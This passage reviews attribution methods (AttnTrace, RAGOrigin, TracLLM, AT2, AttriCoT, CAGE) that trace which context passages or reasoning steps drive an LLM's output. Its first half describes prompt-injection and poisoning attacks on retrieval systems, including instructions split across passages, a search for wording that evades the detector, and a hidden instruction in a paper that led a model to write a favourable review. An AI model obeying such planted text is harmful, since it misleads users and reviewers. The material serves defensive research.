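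Scoring texts separately can fail when they have an effect only in combination. Zhang and colleagues designed RAGOrigin to trace false passages in retrieval systems, and it scores each text independently. Wang and colleagues compared it with AttnTrace. On all six datasets with repeated planted text, RAGOrigin matched or exceeded AttnTrace's precision in less time. On NQ, for example, it reached 0.99 in 3.7 seconds, against 0.96 in 8.5 seconds for AttnTrace. But when Wang and colleagues divided an instruction into four parts that had no effect separately, RAGOrigin's precision on MuSiQue fell to 0.33, while AttnTrace reached 0.78.

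AttnTrace also matches or exceeds TracLLM's accuracy when two planted texts work together. Both methods found 98% of the texts in the prompt-injection version of this test, where the planted texts contain instructions, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM took 389. When the planted texts contained false information instead, AttnTrace found 99% and TracLLM 91%. The model can attend to both texts in one run, so AttnTrace does not have to try combinations. However, the relevant texts must appear together often enough, and a random 40% of the passages includes all four parts of a divided instruction in only about one run in 40. AttnTrace's success with four parts therefore suggests that the model attends to the parts even when some are missing, perhaps because the fixed response still matches their wording.

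A user who expects one source to be enough to produce the response can start by scoring each text on its own, which takes a few seconds. If no single text makes the response likely, the user can then try AttnTrace or TracLLM.

### Why AT2 falls behind on NQ

On MuSiQue, learning the coefficients raised the precision of attention from 0.77 to 0.87. On NQ, AT2 reached only 0.66, while average attention reached 0.87. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads differ from task to task and that AT2 performs worse when several passages compete for attention, but they tested neither explanation. Competition also affects average attention, so it does not by itself explain why AT2 does worse than the average.

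The explanation about heads is plausible, but AT2's original tests included questions from Natural Questions (NQ), and its coefficients transferred well between tasks. Those tests used ordinary Wikipedia articles and evaluated the scores by ablation, so they do not rule out a problem with planted passages.

A difference between the formulas could also explain the result. AT2 adds up the attention on all of a source's tokens, which favours long sources, while the average-attention method in this comparison divides by the number of tokens. This hardly matters on MuSiQue, where the pieces all have about 100 words. The passages in NQ can differ in length, and if the planted ones are shorter than the rest, AT2 will tend to rank them too low. Consistent with this, AT2 beat average attention on all three datasets with 100-word pieces and lost on all three with retrieved passages. Dividing AT2's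 scores by passage length would be an easy way to check this explanation.

### How far the planted-text results apply

AttnTrace's developers ran the comparison, chose the settings and wrote the average-attention baseline. Three of the four also worked on TracLLM, the strongest perturbation-based competitor in the table. AttnTrace's lead also depends on the model. With Qwen-2-7B on MuSiQue, AttnTrace and scoring each text alone both had a precision of 0.93, and TracLLM had 0.94. Scoring each text alone took 4 seconds, AttnTrace 20 and TracLLM 374. On NQ, AttnTrace was still clearly ahead with that model.

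Wang and colleagues counted how many planted texts AttnTrace found and also checked whether removing its selections changed the model's answer. With three planted copies, the model gave the attacker's answer in 77% of MuSiQue cases. Removing the five pieces that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced this to 1%. On NQ, the rate fell from 49% to 4%.

Like success with other planted causes, this result is weak evidence about ordinary answers that draw on many sentences. The ablation tests of AT2 cover such answers better, but they do not include AttnTrace.

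An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might try to write text that changes the answer without attracting attention. Wang and colleagues simulated this on 50 NQ questions, each with one planted text, using a program that searched for such wording. Whenever the attack succeeded, AttnTrace ranked the planted text first. The program could change only 20 tokens at the beginning or end of the text, so a stronger search might do better.

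#### An open model in place of a closed one

Wang and colleagues applied AttnTrace to closed models by giving the closed model's context and response to Llama-3.1-8B and reading Llama's attention weights. On MuSiQue, precision was 0.68 for GPT-5's responses, almost the same as the 0.69 for Llama's own. Removing the five highest-ranked pieces of context lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

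AttnTrace was also tested on an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to reviewers' language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review, and AttnTrace, using Llama, took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the instruction first.

These results show that an open model can locate planted text that influenced a closed one, but not that the two models use a context in the same way. The planted text often names the answer given in the response, so almost any capable model would connect them. As with AttriBoT's proxy models, the open model can miss a dependence specific to the closed model. The removal test on the closed model is therefore essential, and it requires only one more response.

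### Attribution for every step of a chain of reasoning

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces AttriCoT, which uses a modest number of forward passes to measure how each step of a model's reasoning depends on the question and on earlier steps. It divides the question and the model's output into units, such as sentences, then deletes one unit at a time and records the average log-probability per token of each later unit.

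A single run measures how deleting one unit affects all the later steps. With 10 units in the question and 90 in the output, 100 ablated runs and one run on the intact text give 4,905 scores, one for each pair of an output unit and an earlier unit. Explaining every step separately would take thousands of runs.

AttriCoT then fits a linear formula for each output unit. If it deletes only single units and uses no sparsity penalty, the fitted weights are exactly the leave-one-out scores, so the fit adds nothing. An extended version doubles the number of runs and deletes random pairs of units in the extra runs.

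The evaluation deleted the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of them, and measured the area under the curve of the falling log-probability. Higher values are better. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. "DS" marks models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
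| AttriCoT, twice the runs | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors, better version | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Asking a language model, best result | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention changed in one block, best result | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

Thought Anchors, by Bogdan and colleagues, uses about the same number of forward passes as AttriCoT. It masks each sentence and measures how much the whole next-token distribution changes, whereas AttriCoT measures the probability of the tokens the model wrote. The evaluation also uses that probability, which favours AttriCoT. AttriCoT led by 3% to 19% on GSM8K. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two methods were within 4% of each other, and Thought Anchors was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B.

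The method in the last row of the table is meant to save time. After one full forward pass, it switches off the attention to each unit in a single transformer block and sends the result to the output through a small network, skipping the rest of the model. Even with the best choice of block, its scores are about half of AttriCoT's or less. It largely misses effects that pass through several blocks. AT2, by contrast, combines attention heads from every layer and is trained on the effects of full ablations.

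Doubling the number of runs improved AttriCoT's scores by less than 1%. In the example with 100 units, the additional runs would test only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so the small gain is weak evidence that interactions between steps are rare. Chains of reasoning often repeat facts and intermediate results, and when they do, AttriCoT has the same weakness as leave-one-out.

AttriCoT also showed that the question's units mattered most for the first reasoning steps, then gradually less, before becoming more important again in the middle or later part of the reasoning. The paper suggests that the model is checking a possible answer against the question, but leaves testing this to later work.

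### Adding up influence along the chain

When AttriCoT deletes a step, it leaves all the others in place, so its scores miss influence that passes through intermediate steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which also counts this indirect influence.

For each sentence the model generates, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score every earlier sentence. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest into shares that add up to one. To find the influence of a prompt sentence on the answer, it multiplies the shares along each path between them and adds the products. Suppose step 1 depends entirely on prompt sentence A, and the answer gets a share of 0.7 from step 1 and 0.3 from prompt sentence B. CAGE gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, while a method that scores only direct influence gives A zero.

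If $W$ is the matrix of these shares, with row $i$ containing the shares for sentence $i$, the sum over all paths is

$$W+W^2+W^3+\cdots=W(I-W)^{-1}.$$

The series ends after a finite number of terms because each part of the text can influence only later parts. The matrix calculation takes little time compared with the runs that fill $W$.

Gradient methods can be slower than perturbation, which is usually the slower approach, because they need a separate backward pass for each generated sentence. For a prompt of 10 sentences and an output of 90, leave-one-out fills the attribution matrix with 101 forward passes. A plain gradient needs 90 backward passes, and integrated gradients with the 20 points that CAGE used needs 1,800. Attention weights for all pairs come from a single forward pass.

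CAGE's developers tested it on maths problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. Their *coverage* measure is the proportion of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. A second test deletes prompt sentences in order of their scores and measures the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. The table compares integrated gradients (IG) with leave-one-out (LOO), both with CAGE.

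| Model | Coverage, IG | Coverage, LOO | Deletion, IG | Deletion, LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.635 | 0.420 | 0.229 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.151 | 0.437 | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.414 | 0.442 | 0.297 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.580 | 0.425 | 0.196 | 0.154 |

On coverage, leave-one-out and integrated gradients each do better on two of the four models, but integrated gradients varies much more. On the deletion test, leave-one-out does better on all four. The test favors leave-one-out because both replace sentences with the same end-of-sequence tokens. Coverage has a different bias. It assumes that every relevant sentence should matter about equally, but a model could depend much more on one number in a problem than on another.

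CAGE considerably improved the coverage of leave-one-out, for example from 0.191 to 0.442 on Qwen 3 4B. It changed the coverage of integrated gradients only slightly, and lowered it for two of the four models. Adding paths therefore matters more for some methods than for others, although the reason is not clear from the tests.

The scaling in CAGE can also exaggerate the influence of the prompt. For each generated sentence, CAGE scales the scores of earlier sentences to add up to one, even if the model would have written that sentence whatever came before. Weak dependence can therefore look as strong as strong dependence, as with a stock phrase such as "Let me check this". CAGE also discards negative scores, which hides sentences that made a later one less likely. Keeping the original sizes of the effects would show which sentences depend on earlier text at all, but the scores would no longer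 add up to one.

CAGE's comparison leaves out surrogate methods, including ContextCite and AT2. AT2 could fill the matrix from attention weights the model has already computed, which would take far less compute than 101 forward passes. AT2's tests on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B covered only the influence of the context and reasoning on the final response, so someone would first have to check its scores between reasoning steps against ablations.
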